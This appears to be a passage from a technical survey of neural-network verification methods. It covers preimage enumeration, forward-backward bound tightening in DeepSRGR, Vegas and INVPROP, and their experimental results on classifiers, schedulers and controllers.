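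Vincent and Schwager's method, RPM, also works in more than two dimensions. It evaluates the network at one input, reads off the activation pattern and writes down the inequalities under which that pattern holds, one per neuron. It then uses linear programs to find which inequalities form the region's sides. Each side borders a neighbouring region, whose pattern RPM finds by changing the neurons that switch at that boundary. It continues from neighbour to neighbour until it has covered the input region. In the running example, RPM can start at (0.5, 0.2), where both neurons are active and the region has sides on the lines x1 = x2 and x1 = −x2. Crossing x1 = x2 switches off a2, and crossing x1 = −x2 switches off a1. Both neighbours border the region where both neurons are inactive.

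Because RPM produces complete regions one at a time, it can stop at the first one that contains a bad input. A layer-by-layer method has no usable result until it reaches the last layer. Vincent and Schwager report that RPM found unsafe inputs for ACAS Xu faster than a leading layer-by-layer method. If the property is true, though, RPM still has to visit every region, and the bad set does not reduce their number.

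The number of regions depends heavily on how many inputs can vary. Vincent and Schwager give Nⁿ as a rule of thumb for a network with N neurons and n inputs, far below the theoretical maximum of 2ᴺ. Their example with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons has 166 regions, compared with 400 by the rule of thumb and a theoretical maximum of over a million. The largest system they analysed, which steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images, has about 100,000 regions. They describe this as two orders of magnitude more than other approaches had handled.

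The same rule suggests why a full analysis of ACAS Xu is out of reach. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes its networks as having six hidden layers of 50 neurons, or 300 in total, though Sotoudeh and Thakur give five layers. With 300 neurons, the rule predicts 90,000 regions for two inputs, roughly two to three times what Sotoudeh and Thakur found, and 2.4 trillion for all five. Listing the 2.4 trillion would take about 25 years at the roughly 3,000 regions per second that Sotoudeh and Thakur's method achieved in two dimensions. This is a crude extrapolation, and most properties concern a smaller part of the input space.

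Marzari and colleagues tried a different exact method that uses an ordinary verifier. The verifier checks whether a box of inputs contains a bad input and whether it contains a good one. If it contains both, the method cuts the box in half and repeats the two checks on each half. It stops when every box is entirely good or entirely bad, which must happen eventually because the method treats the inputs as points on a fine grid. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, this took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five or ten inputs, or on ACAS Xu, it did not finish within 24 hours.

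Analysing these 64-neuron networks took hours, while SyReNN analysed slices of a much larger one in seconds. The experiments used different networks and hardware, so the times are not directly comparable, but the shape of the pieces probably explains much of the gap. The boundary between good and bad inputs is usually slanted. A polygon can follow a slanted edge with one inequality, while boxes have to approximate it with ever smaller steps, down to the resolution of the grid, and each step requires up to two verifier calls.

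### Deciding, counting and describing

Three different problems are involved here, and the complexity results do not cover them all in the same way.

As discussed earlier, deciding whether the input region contains a bad input is NP-complete. Marzari and colleagues credit this result to Katz and colleagues (2017). The problem is in NP because the activation pattern of a bad input is a short proof of a "yes" answer. The pattern is hard to find, but once it is given, a linear program can quickly confirm that a bad input exists.

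The counting problem is to find how many inputs in the region the network maps into the bad set. Marzari and colleagues assume that the inputs lie on a grid, so that this number is finite, and prove that the problem is #P-complete. Their proof builds on the one by Katz and colleagues, which turns a logical formula into a network that has a bad input exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Marzari and colleagues show that the satisfying assignments and the bad inputs correspond one to one, so counting bad inputs is as hard as counting satisfying assignments, a standard #P-complete problem. They need this correspondence because the counting version of an NP-complete problem is not automatically #P-complete.

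Recent papers state the result for a third problem, computing the exact preimage. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, call this problem #P-hard and cite Marzari and colleagues. They link the hardness to the exponential number of activation patterns, but the original proof relies on counting, and its theorem does not mention polyhedra. If the preimage is a list of grid points, the hardness of counting carries over easily, because the entries in the list can be counted. The step is less direct for a union of polyhedra, because counting the grid points inside them can itself be hard. The claim therefore follows for any description of the preimage that lets the count be found quickly, but other descriptions need a further argument.

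A union of polyhedra can also be too long to write down, which is a simpler obstacle that does not depend on complexity theory. Let a network with n inputs compute y = |x1| + … + |xn|, for which 2n ReLU neurons are enough, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Let the bad set be y ≥ 1. There are 2ⁿ points whose coordinates are all either 1/n or −1/n, and all of them are bad because they give y = 1. Any two of these points differ in at least one coordinate, and that coordinate is 0 at their midpoint, so the midpoint gives y < 1 and is not bad. A polyhedron that contains two points also contains their midpoint, so no two of the 2ⁿ points can share a piece, and the preimage needs at least 2ⁿ pieces.

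With 30 inputs, this network has 60 neurons and a preimage of more than a billion pieces, but checking whether the property holds can still be trivial. If every input lies between −0.01 and 0.01, interval propagation bounds each neuron by 0.01 and y by 0.6, which proves the property without computing any of the pieces.

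## How do forward and backward passes tighten each other?

The exact backward calculation proves y < 2.5 in the running example, but the number of cases can double with every neuron. Forward abstraction is cheap but fails on the same property. A forward-backward loop keeps the approximate shapes of forward abstraction and uses the bad set to shrink them:

1. Run a forward pass from the input region to get bounds on every neuron.
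2. Assume that the output is bad, and add this assumption as a constraint on the output layer.
3. Move back one layer at a time. At each layer, find bounds on the values that could still lead to a bad output, and intersect them with the forward bounds.
4. Run another forward pass with the smaller bounds, and repeat.

If the intersection of the forward and backward bounds is empty at any layer, no permitted input leads to a bad output, so the property holds. If the bounds stop shrinking before that happens, the verifier has to split the problem or call an exact solver.

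### A proof without a split

In the running example, the first forward pass limits a1 and a2 to at most 2. The assumption y ≥ 2.5 then forces a1 ≥ 0.5, as before, and likewise a2 ≥ 0.5. A ReLU has a positive output only when it is active, so both neurons are active and a1 = z1 and a2 = z2. The next forward pass therefore needs no relaxation and gives y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. This contradicts y ≥ 2.5.

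The exact method split the same problem into four cases. Here the output constraint rules out three of them before the verifier considers any case separately.

Adding y ≥ 2.5 to a linear program for the whole network would not have been enough, because the ReLU triangles still allow y = 3. The proof depends on using the output constraint to tighten the hidden neurons' bounds, which determine the triangles.

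The bound a1 ≥ 0.5 does not hold on the whole square, but using it here is sound because the loop is a proof by contradiction. If a counterexample existed, the first forward bounds would contain the value it gives each neuron. Each backward step removes only values that cannot occur in a run with a bad output, so it would keep the counterexample's values, and so would every later pass. An empty set therefore means no counterexample exists.

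The tightened bounds are harder to reuse than ordinary forward bounds. Bounds computed for y ≥ 2.5 are also valid for y ≥ 3, because every output above 3 is also above 2.5, but not for y ≥ 1.5. For a ten-label classifier, the loop normally needs a separate backward pass for each of the nine wrong labels.

### Validity intervals

The idea dates from the mid-1990s. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun wanted to describe a trained network by rules such as "if the input lies in this box, the class is C". To prove a rule, Thrun assumed that some input in the box belonged to a different class and looked for a contradiction.

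Thrun's validity interval analysis keeps one interval per neuron and shrinks the intervals by working both forward and backward through the network. The intervals on either side of each weight layer give linear constraints, and linear programs find the smallest and largest values each neuron can take under them. Thrun's networks used the sigmoid activation function, which always increases, so the method can take an interval backward through it by applying the inverse function to both ends. The process converges because the intervals never grow.

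Each linear program covers only one weight layer, so the layers share only intervals, and the running example needs an extra round as a result. The first backward pass gives z1 ≥ 0.5 and z2 ≥ 0.5. Within the square, these imply x1 ≥ 0.5 and −0.5 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.5, and they limit z1 and z2 to at most 1.5. With only these intervals, z1 + z2 can still reach 3, so there is no contradiction yet. In the second round, a1 and a2 must each be at least 1, which means x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x1 − x2 ≥ 1. The only point of the square that satisfies both is x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where y = 2, which completes the proof.

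Thrun acknowledged that treating the layers separately could prevent the method from verifying correct rules, and that solving the many linear programs could take a lot of computation. The main test used a network that predicts the position of a robot arm from its joint angles. Thrun started from a single arm position and enlarged a box around it for as long as the analysis could prove the whole box safe. One rule is that the arm cannot hit the table if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third's is at most 27.3 degrees, whatever the other joints do. This rule covers 17.1% of all joint configurations. But rules near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions covered much smaller regions, and 10,000 rules together covered only 84.4% of the space.

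Forets and Schilling repeated another of Thrun's experiments, on a small network trained to imitate XOR. In one run, they restricted one input and required an output of at least 0.5. The loop cut the range of the other input to [0, 0.41] and lowered the upper bound on the output to 0.86, compared with 0.94 from forward propagation alone. In another run, the input and output constraints were incompatible, and the intervals became empty after the first iteration.

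### Removing one wrong label at a time

DeepSRGR, from *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), combines the loop with DeepPoly's linear bounds. It starts from the overlap between DeepPoly's over-approximation and the bad set. The paper calls this overlap a spurious region if it contains no real counterexample. A classifier has one such overlap for each wrong label that DeepPoly cannot rule out.

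DeepSRGR handles the wrong labels one by one. For each one, it adds the constraint that this label scores at least as high as the correct one, and solves linear programs to find new bounds on every input and every unstable neuron. Then it runs DeepPoly again with these bounds. Once it has ruled out a label, it keeps the constraint that this label scores lower than the correct one while it handles the next.

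These linear programs cover the whole network, so they keep dependencies that Thrun's method loses between layers. In the running example, DeepPoly's bound y ≤ x1 + 2 and the assumption y ≥ 2.5 together give x1 ≥ 0.5. The smallest possible value of z1 = x1 + x2 is then −0.5, and the same holds for z2. Both neurons are still unstable, but their range has shrunk from [−2, 2] to [−0.5, 2], which lowers the upper line of each triangle from z/2 + 1 to 0.8·z + 0.4. The second DeepPoly pass gives

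- y ≤ 0.8·(z1 + z2) + 0.8
- y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8
- y ≤ 2.4.

This proves the property without determining whether either neuron is active. The bound z1 ≥ −0.5 is looser than the earlier z1 ≥ 0.5 because the triangle relaxation allows a1 to be positive when z1 is negative, whereas a real ReLU would output 0.

Yang and colleagues also describe how to shrink the region further. The network's scores change continuously, so if the input region contains both a correctly classified input and a misclassified one, the correct label must tie with another label for the top score somewhere between them. DeepSRGR can therefore search only for ties, which replaces an inequality with an equation.

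Repeating the loop does not always improve the bounds. Suppose a neuron's range shrinks from [−2, 3] to [−2, 1]. DeepPoly then switches its lower line from a ≥ z to a ≥ 0, because that now leaves the smaller area. The new constraints allow the point z = 1, a = 0, which the old ones excluded, so they are looser there. If such switches continue, the bounds may never converge, and DeepSRGR stops after five rounds by default.

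The main experiment used 50 images of handwritten digits per network, with pixel changes large enough to make the proofs difficult.

| Hidden layers | Pixel change | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by DeepSRGR | Average DeepSRGR time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 neurons | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 781 s |
| 6 × 100 neurons | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 1,689 s |
| 6 × 200 neurons | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 6,178 s |
| 9 × 200 neurons | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 8,960 s |

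DeepSRGR proved 127 of the 200 properties and DeepPoly proved 72. The longest run took over 17 hours, even though the server could run up to 96 processes at once, and much of the time went to solving linear programs. Raising the limit to 20 rounds proved two of the 15 properties still unproved on the smallest network, and raising it to 50 proved no more.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. Yang and colleagues ignored floating-point errors because linear programming with guaranteed rounding was too slow for their experiments.

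### Two shapes per layer

*Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* generalizes the loop to work with intervals, zonotopes, DeepPoly and similar domains. Its tool, Vegas, stores two shapes for each layer, one from the forward passes and one from the backward passes. Each shape contains every value the layer can take in a run that starts in the input region and ends in the bad set. Initially, neither shape excludes any values.

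In a forward pass, Vegas applies the domain's usual rule to both shapes of the previous layer and intersects the two results. This roughly doubles the work of an ordinary forward pass, but the result is at least as precise. If the shape at the output layer does not overlap the bad set, the property holds and Vegas stops.

Otherwise, Vegas starts a backward pass from the output. For every neuron, it solves two linear programs, one for the smallest value that could lead to a bad output and one for the largest. Their constraints are

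- the exact equations of all later affine layers,
- linear relaxations of all later activation functions,
- the current forward bounds on those layers,
- the assumption that the output is bad.

Vegas then intersects the layer's backward shape with the new bounds. The linear programs leave out the layers before the neuron, so those layers affect the result only through the forward bounds. Vegas does not tighten the input layer.

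The soundness proof starts at the output layer, where every bad run satisfies the constraints. Each step back a layer adds only constraints that every bad run also satisfies, because the affine equations are exact and the relaxations and forward bounds are over-approximations. The minimum and maximum that the linear programs compute for a neuron therefore enclose its value in every bad run.

In one of the paper's examples, a single backward pass is enough to prove a property of a small network. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs, x10 and x11. Its activation function is Leaky ReLU, here max(0.1·z, z), which multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 instead of replacing them with zero. The property is x11 > x10, which DeepPoly's forward bounds are too loose to prove.

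Vegas therefore assumes x10 ≥ x11. In the last hidden layer, the backward pass lowers the upper bound on one neuron's output to −0.275. The forward pass had already given a lower bound of −0.3, so the whole range is now negative. Leaky ReLU is linear on negative numbers, so this neuron no longer needs a relaxation. In the first hidden layer, the backward pass finds that neuron x4 must lie in [−7.5, −1.5] for the output to violate the property. The forward pass shows that x4 stays in [−0.1, 1] for all permitted inputs. The two intervals don't overlap, so the property holds.

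If a backward pass does not finish the proof, Vegas runs another round. It stops when a round fixes no more neurons as active or inactive, which usually happens within six rounds. This rule is sensible because a fixed neuron no longer needs a relaxation. However, it can stop Vegas too early, since bounds can also improve while every neuron remains unstable, as they do in DeepSRGR's proof of the running example.

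If the loop ends without a proof, Vegas passes the tightened bounds to Gurobi, an optimisation program that solves an exact mixed-integer encoding of the problem. The tighter bounds leave Gurobi with fewer cases to search.

### The scheduler experiments

The main tests concern Decima, a graph neural network that decides which job a computing cluster should work on next. Each job consists of stages, and Decima scores every stage that is ready to run. The property to prove is strategy-proofness, which means users cannot get their jobs scheduled sooner by exaggerating the jobs' size. The tests allowed a user to overstate the total duration and number of tasks by up to 20 times.

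Of the 298 queries, 66 had five jobs and 232 had ten. The unrolled networks had 140 layers, counting affine and activation layers separately, and a median of 5,845 activation functions for five jobs and 10,997 for ten. The queries were made difficult by taking them from moments when Decima gave the two leading jobs similar scores.

The baseline ran one DeepPoly pass and then Gurobi, which is equivalent to the best complete setting of ERAN, an existing DeepPoly-based verifier. The other two configurations added either one backward pass or the full loop before calling Gurobi. Each query had 32 processor threads and a one-hour limit.

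| Method before Gurobi | Five jobs: solved of 66 | Average time | Ten jobs: solved of 232 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 26 | 1,259 s | 207 | 221 s |
| One backward pass | 46 | 677 s | 224 | 206 s |
| Full loop | 49 | 777 s | 226 | 324 s |

The averages cover only solved queries, so each is taken over a different set of queries. In a direct comparison of running times, the forward-only baseline was faster on some easy queries, and the backward pass had a clear advantage only with time limits above 100 seconds. One backward pass solved 37 more queries than the baseline, and the full loop solved only five more than that. The full loop was more useful on the hardest queries. It had left 23 unsolved, and with a two-hour limit it solved four of them, while the single backward pass solved one.

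The baseline isolates the effect of the backward passes well, but it does not show how Vegas compares with other verifiers. *Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* includes no such comparison because, to the authors' knowledge, no available tool could handle these networks without substantial extra work.

The paper reports 257 proofs, 20 counterexamples and 28 undecided queries for Decima. These add up to 305 instead of 298, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The counterexamples still show that Decima is not always strategy-proof.

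A second experiment removed Gurobi and limited exaggeration to a factor of eight. The forward pass alone proved none of the 298 queries. Adding one backward pass proved 105, and the full loop proved 119. The method also worked on ordinary digit classifiers with pixel changes of up to 0.02.

| Network | Forward only | One backward pass | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 neurons | 31 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 56 of 100 |
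| 8 × 100 neurons | 24 of 100 | 43 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

The benefit is not limited to very deep networks, though on these two classifiers the average time per solved case rose from about 1 second with the forward pass alone to about 3 seconds with the full loop.

Vegas can also avoid repeating the loop for every part of a bad set. Strategy-proofness requires that Decima choose none of the dishonest user's stages, so checking each stage separately would take many runs. Decima applies the same small network to a list of numbers describing each stage, and Vegas can enclose several of these lists in one box and check them together. If the check fails, Vegas removes one stage from the group, checks it separately and tries again with the rest. On 92 queries with at least four such stages, grouping cut the total time on solved queries by almost half and let Vegas solve one more.

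The last experiment checked sequences of five scheduling decisions, which Vegas handles by repeatedly calling the single-decision method. A simplified version that ignored earlier decisions proved 19 of 30 properties. An exact version that reused the unchanged parts of the network settled all 30, proving 22 and finding counterexamples to the other eight, but took about three times as long in total.

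### What the linear programs cost

*Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* describes solving the linear programs as tractable because neurons in the same layer can be processed in parallel, but the layers must still be processed one after another. For the median network with ten jobs, two linear programs per activation function makes about 22,000 per backward pass, or 132,000 over six rounds. The linear programs also get larger toward the input, since each one includes all the layers after its neuron, so doubling the size of a network can more than double the work.

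In the experiment without Gurobi, a query with ten jobs took about 38 seconds on average when one backward pass solved it. That is worthwhile if the alternative is an hour of exact search, but not if Gurobi could solve the query in a few seconds.

In DeepSRGR's main experiment, the largest network had six times as many neurons as the smallest (1,800 versus 300) and took more than eleven times as long on average. The pixel changes also differed, so network size alone may not explain the increase. DeepSRGR saves some work by tightening only the inputs and unstable neurons, but each of its linear programs covers the whole network, and it has to start again for every wrong label.

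Later work reduced both the number of separate refinements and the computation needed for each bound. *ARENA* (Zhong, Ta and Khoo, 2023) uses convex-hull techniques to rule out several wrong labels together, which reduces the repeated work in DeepSRGR. Zhong and colleagues report verifying more images than PRIMA and α,β-CROWN, two leading verifiers of the time. Kotha and colleagues still tighten all layers repeatedly, but replace the linear programs with bounds that a GPU can compute directly. α,β-CROWN now includes their method. Clip-and-Verify also tightens bounds without a linear-programming solver, and does so during branch and bound.

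## Can output constraints be used without a linear-programming solver?

INVPROP, by Kotha and colleagues, replaces the linear programs of DeepSRGR and Vegas with back-substitution and one adjustable number for each output constraint. An older method, symbolic interpolation, also over-approximates preimages layer by layer, but uses solvers that need more computation.

### Interpolation between bad values and known good ones

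*Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (Dathathri, Gao and Murray, 2019) over-approximates preimages with Craig interpolants, a tool from logic. If two formulas A and B contradict each other, an interpolant is a third formula that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only variables that A and B share. Seen as a set, the interpolant contains everything in A and nothing in B, so it over-approximates A, and B limits how loose the approximation can be.

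The method starts at the output and moves back one layer at a time. At each layer, A describes all values that the layer maps into the set found for the next layer (at the last layer, into the bad set). B is a finite list of values that the tool collects by running the network on sampled inputs with acceptable outputs. A and B cannot overlap because the next layer's set already excludes the same samples, so an interpolant always exists. This interpolant becomes the set for the current layer. The final set contains every bad input and none of the samples.

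In the running example, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) both give the acceptable output y = 2. Their hidden values (a1, a2) are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The bad hidden values satisfy a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5, so a1 + a2 ≥ 2.2 is a possible interpolant. No point of the square gives a sum of 2.2 or more, which proves the property. With (0, 0) as the only sample, a1 + a2 ≥ 1 would also be a possible interpolant, but the proof would fail because many points of the square give hidden values that satisfy it.

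Since many interpolants qualify, Dathathri and colleagues use an algorithm that tends to produce simple ones made up of a few polytopes. It finds flat boundaries that separate examples of A from examples of B, then checks whether the resulting set misses any part of A. If so, it adds the missed part to its examples and repeats the process.

The check, which needs an exact verifier for each layer, takes the most computation of any part of the method. In tests on networks with up to four hidden layers of 20 neurons, the running time grew almost linearly with depth but exponentially with the number of neurons per layer. The method also solves linear programs to get forward bounds that limit the search.

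The resulting sets can be very compact. In one test, a neural network balanced a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The over-approximation of the inputs that lead to "left" consisted of only two half-spaces and took less than five minutes to compute. A controller that pushed left inside this set and right outside it matched the network's perfect score of 200. The sets were also used to prove, in 0.124 seconds, that the network keeps the pole's angular velocity within 0.5 after one step if the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity all start within 0.1 of zero. With a limit of 0.3, the solver found a counterexample that reached 0.31.

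The sets can also answer many questions about the same network. Dathathri and colleagues trained a classifier with four hidden layers of 16 neurons to predict which quadrant a point lies in. Using an over-approximation and an under-approximation of one quadrant's preimage, they settled robustness queries at 49 of 50 points in 1.4 seconds total. For a swimming robot with eight state variables, they built a monitor that flags a noisy reading if the true state could cause a large torque. The monitor took an average of 0.14 seconds per reading. But they recommend direct verification when a user has only a few simple robustness properties to check, because computing and handling the sets is then unnecessary.

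### Moving the output constraint into the objective

INVPROP bounds the bad inputs in chosen directions. For a direction c, it tries to find the smallest value m of cᵀx among the inputs in the region whose outputs are bad. Every bad input satisfies cᵀx ≥ m, and any number below m gives a valid but looser bound. For instance, if c = (1, 0), then cᵀx is x1, and the result is a lower bound on x1. Repeating this for several directions encloses the bad inputs in a convex shape.

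Finding m exactly requires solving a mixed-integer program. Replacing each unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation turns this into a linear program, but Kotha and colleagues found that solving it repeatedly for every neuron took too much computation. They instead compute a lower bound on the linear program's optimal value using its Lagrangian dual, a standard way to turn constraints into terms of the objective.

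Suppose the bad set consists of the outputs with Hy + d ≤ 0. The dual gives each of these inequalities a multiplier, collected in a vector γ ≥ 0, and the problem becomes

minimise cᵀx + γᵀ(H·f(x) + d) over all x in the input region.

For a bad input, every entry of H·f(x) + d is zero or negative, so the added term cannot raise the objective above cᵀx. The minimum over the whole region is therefore at most m. This is true for every γ ≥ 0, so INVPROP can stop searching for good multipliers at any time.

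In the running example, the bad set is 2.5 − y ≤ 0. To bound x1 from below, INVPROP minimises x1 + γ(2.5 − y). Back-substitution has already shown that y ≤ x1 + 2, so

- x1 + γ(2.5 − y) ≥ x1 + γ(0.5 − x1)
- = (1 − γ)·x1 + 0.5γ.

Since x1 lies between −1 and 1, the smallest value of the last line is 0.5γ − |1 − γ|.

| γ | Lower bound on x1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 |

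Setting γ to zero removes the output constraint and leaves ordinary bound propagation, which in this example gives the edge of the square as the bound. The best choice is γ = 1, which removes x1 from the expression and gives x1 ≥ 0.5. DeepSRGR gets the same bound by solving a linear program.

The network now appears in the objective, as it does in forward verification, instead of in a constraint. Kotha and colleagues show that the problem is equivalent to bounding the output of a slightly larger network, with an extra direct connection from input to output. Existing forward tools can therefore do most of the calculation. INVPROP still counts as backward analysis under the threshold test, because raising the threshold from 2.5 to 3 raises the best bound on x1 from 0.5 to 1.

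In a deeper network, back-substitution starts at the output, where γ sets the initial coefficients, and continues through every layer to the input. INVPROP also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines, as α-CROWN does. Each bound has its own slopes and multipliers, and a GPU can optimise all the bounds in a layer in parallel.

### Why one pass is not enough

The bound x1 ≥ 0.5 does not prove the property by itself, since the old bound y ≤ x1 + 2 still allows y = 3. INVPROP also has to tighten the hidden neurons. For z1 = x1 + x2, the same substitution gives

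z1 + γ(2.5 − y) ≥ (1 − γ)·x1 + x2 + 0.5γ.

With γ = 1, the smallest value on the square is −0.5, so z1 and z2 both lie in [−0.5, 2]. DeepSRGR found the same ranges, and they give the same improved bound, y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4.

If INVPROP tightens x1 again using this improved bound, it proves directly that there are no bad inputs. The expression is now at least (1 − 1.6γ)·x1 + 1.7γ. For large γ, this is smallest at x1 = 1, where it equals 1 + 0.1γ. At γ = 10, every bad input would need x1 ≥ 2, which is impossible in the square. The bound keeps growing with γ because the minimum over an empty set is infinite.

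Ordinary bound propagation can process the layers once, in order, because each layer's bounds depend only on earlier layers. With an output constraint, a neuron's bounds also depend on the relaxations of later layers, and those relaxations depend on the bounds of earlier layers. INVPROP therefore starts with forward bounds that are quick to compute, tightens every layer from the last hidden layer back to the input, and repeats the tightening until the bounds on the input stop improving. The intermediate bounds do not depend on the direction c, so INVPROP computes them once for all directions.

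Kotha and colleagues use an example network to illustrate why both sides need to be combined. The network has one input, x, between −2 and 2. Its hidden neurons compute z1 = x and z2 = x + 1, and its output is y = max(0, z1) + max(0, z2). The output must lie between 1 and 1.02.

- The layers before z1 show only that z1 lies in [−2, 2].
- The layers after z1 show only that z1 ≤ 1.02.
- All the constraints together show that z1 lies in [0, 0.01].

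The last range is about 300 times narrower than the overlap of the first two. A negative z1 would make z2 less than 1 and y too small, but showing this requires the relation z2 = z1 + 1 from the first layer as well as the output constraint. Vegas's linear programs leave out the earlier layers, so they would not include this relation.

In one of the control tests described below, repetition narrowed the intermediate bounds by about two orders of magnitude and reduced the volume of the final over-approximation by about four orders of magnitude.

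### Large gains on control problems

In the control tests, Kotha and colleagues look for the states that will lead a moving system into an obstacle. They encode one time step, including the neural controller and the system's motion, as a single network, and chain copies of it to cover several steps. The preimage of the obstacle is then the set of states to avoid. They compare INVPROP with ReBreach-LP (Rober and colleagues, 2022), which relies on linear programs and does not use the obstacle to tighten the hidden neurons' bounds.

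The double integrator is an object that moves along a line. Its state is its position and velocity, and the controller sets its acceleration. The test goes back up to ten steps from the obstacle, and at ten steps the combined network has 21 layers. INVPROP enclosed each preimage with 40 straight edges at evenly spaced angles. Kotha and colleagues measured precision as the volume of the over-approximation divided by that of the true preimage, so a perfect result would be 1. They estimated both volumes from a million samples.

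The second system is a quadrotor drone with six state variables, three of them for position. The test covers one time step, and both methods enclose the dangerous positions in a box.

| System | Method | Splitting | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | ReBreach-LP | Input region | 4,021.47 times the true volume | 42.86 s |
| Double integrator | INVPROP | None | 1.46 times the true volume | 17.89 s |
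| Quadrotor | ReBreach-LP | None | Volume 64 | 11.8 s |
| Quadrotor | ReBreach-LP | 15,625 partitions of the output set | Volume 0.064 | 662.2 s |
| Quadrotor | INVPROP | None | Volume 0.0000249 | 213.8 s |

On the double integrator, INVPROP's result was over 2,700 times tighter than ReBreach-LP's and took less than half the time. ReBreach-LP's bounds became looser with each step backward. INVPROP avoids this because it analyses the whole chain against the original obstacle, instead of using the over-approximation from one step as the target for the next.

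The size of the quadrotor improvement is less certain. Kotha and colleagues say that INVPROP's box is 257 times smaller than the best one from ReBreach-LP, but the volumes in their table differ by a factor of about 2,570. One of these figures is probably wrong by a factor of ten. INVPROP was also much slower than ReBreach-LP without partitions, though ReBreach-LP's box was then far too large to be comparable.

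DRIP, a later method than ReBreach-LP, does use the output set to tighten the bounds on the input. Kotha and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because its implementation became numerically unstable over ten steps. They report that INVPROP also gave tighter bounds than DRIP in preliminary experiments.

Another test compared INVPROP with exact optimisation on a classifier with two inputs and an extra output for "this input is unlike the training data". The task was to enclose all the inputs classified as similar to the training data, meaning that at least one of the two ordinary scores exceeds the extra one. This condition depends on the maximum of the two ordinary scores, so Kotha and colleagues added a ReLU layer to compute it.

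| Method | Input splitting | Volume relative to the true set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | No | 1.47 | 1,562.26 s |
| INVPROP | No | 4.39 | 3.77 s |
| INVPROP | Four parts | 1.14 | 12.02 s |

The exact solver could not do better than 1.47 because it had to enclose the true set, which is not convex, in a convex shape. Splitting the input space gave INVPROP a union of four convex shapes, which fits the set better even though the bounds on each shape are approximate. In this case, a few more seconds of splitting helped more than 26 minutes of computing exact bounds.

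### Smaller gains on robustness

Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN to verify robustness. They tested it on the four digit classifiers from the main DeepSRGR experiment, with 50 inputs per network and a five-minute limit per input.

| Hidden layers | Verified by α,β-CROWN | Average time | Verified with INVPROP added | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 neurons | 45 | 7.4 s | 45 | 6.4 s |
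| 6 × 100 neurons | 38 | 6.7 s | 39 | 8.7 s |
| 6 × 200 neurons | 29 | 5.4 s | 30 | 1.0 s |
| 9 × 200 neurons | 37 | 3.2 s | 40 | 1.9 s |

INVPROP raised the total from 149 to 154 of 200. The average times must exclude most of the inputs that reached the time limit, since just five of them would add 30 seconds to an average over 50 inputs.

Kotha and colleagues also list results for DeepSRGR, but they took them from Yang and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning the tool. DeepSRGR's much longer running times were therefore measured on different hardware, without a GPU and with no reported time limit. The comparison does not show how much of the speed-up comes from avoiding linear programs, since much of it could come from the GPU or from branch and bound.

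Kotha and colleagues report that DeepSRGR verified 31 inputs on the third network, which would be more than either version of α,β-CROWN, but Yang and colleagues reported 25. DeepSRGR's result on the second network is also 31, so the 31 for the third network may be a copying error. If 25 is correct, α,β-CROWN with INVPROP verified more inputs than DeepSRGR on all four networks.

The largest test used a version of YOLO, an object-detection network, with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 input values. Of its 464 properties, α,β-CROWN proved 348 in under four seconds each without tightening any intermediate bounds. It proved 48 of the remaining 116 within five minutes. Applying INVPROP to only the last two intermediate layers let it prove six more, leaving 62 unproved, and made almost all of the proofs faster.

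The YOLO benchmark suits INVPROP because an output is bad only if it meets several conditions at once. INVPROP can impose all of them together, which gives a strong constraint. For an ordinary classifier, each wrong label would normally need its own backward pass.

The gains were probably so much larger in the control tests because the input region there provides less information. It contains every state the system might be in, so forward bounds alone are almost useless and nearly all the information comes from the obstacle. A robustness query starts from a small box around one image, which already gives fairly tight forward bounds. α,β-CROWN can also tighten those bounds by splitting, so the output constraint adds less.

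### Costs and current use

Kotha and colleagues say that the time needed to refine all the intermediate bounds grows quadratically with network depth, whereas the time for traditional forward verification grows linearly. Linear growth presumably applies to verifiers that optimise only the final bound, because back-substitution for every hidden neuron is already quadratic. A full round of INVPROP passes through about twice as many layers as a round of ordinary back-substitution, since every bound starts from the output instead of from its own layer. Each round also includes many gradient steps, and INVPROP needs several rounds. Applying the output constraint only to layers near the output reduces the computation, as in the YOLO test.

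High-dimensional inputs are also difficult. A box in d dimensions needs only 2d bounds, but a sphere or another complicated shape needs many more directions to describe well. The 40 directions that were enough in two dimensions would cover a six-dimensional space very sparsely. Kotha and colleagues expect INVPROP to work best with boxes for such inputs and warn that splitting the input region may become impractical.

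α,β-CROWN has included INVPROP since 2023, but its normal procedure appears to be the simpler one described earlier, which keeps the intermediate bounds fixed. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, an undated settings page for the library on which α,β-CROWN is built, gives this behaviour as the default. The tool's competition wins in 2025 and 2026 are therefore not evidence for INVPROP in particular.

The 2025 version does use output constraints in another way, through Clip-and-Verify, which turns α,β-CROWN's linear bound on the output into a constraint on the input. In the running example, y ≤ x1 + 2 proves that every input with x1 < 0.5 is safe, so only inputs with x1 ≥ 0.5 still need checking. Zhou and colleagues point out that verifiers normally discard such a bound if it fails to settle a subproblem. Reusing it takes little extra work because α,β-CROWN has already computed it.

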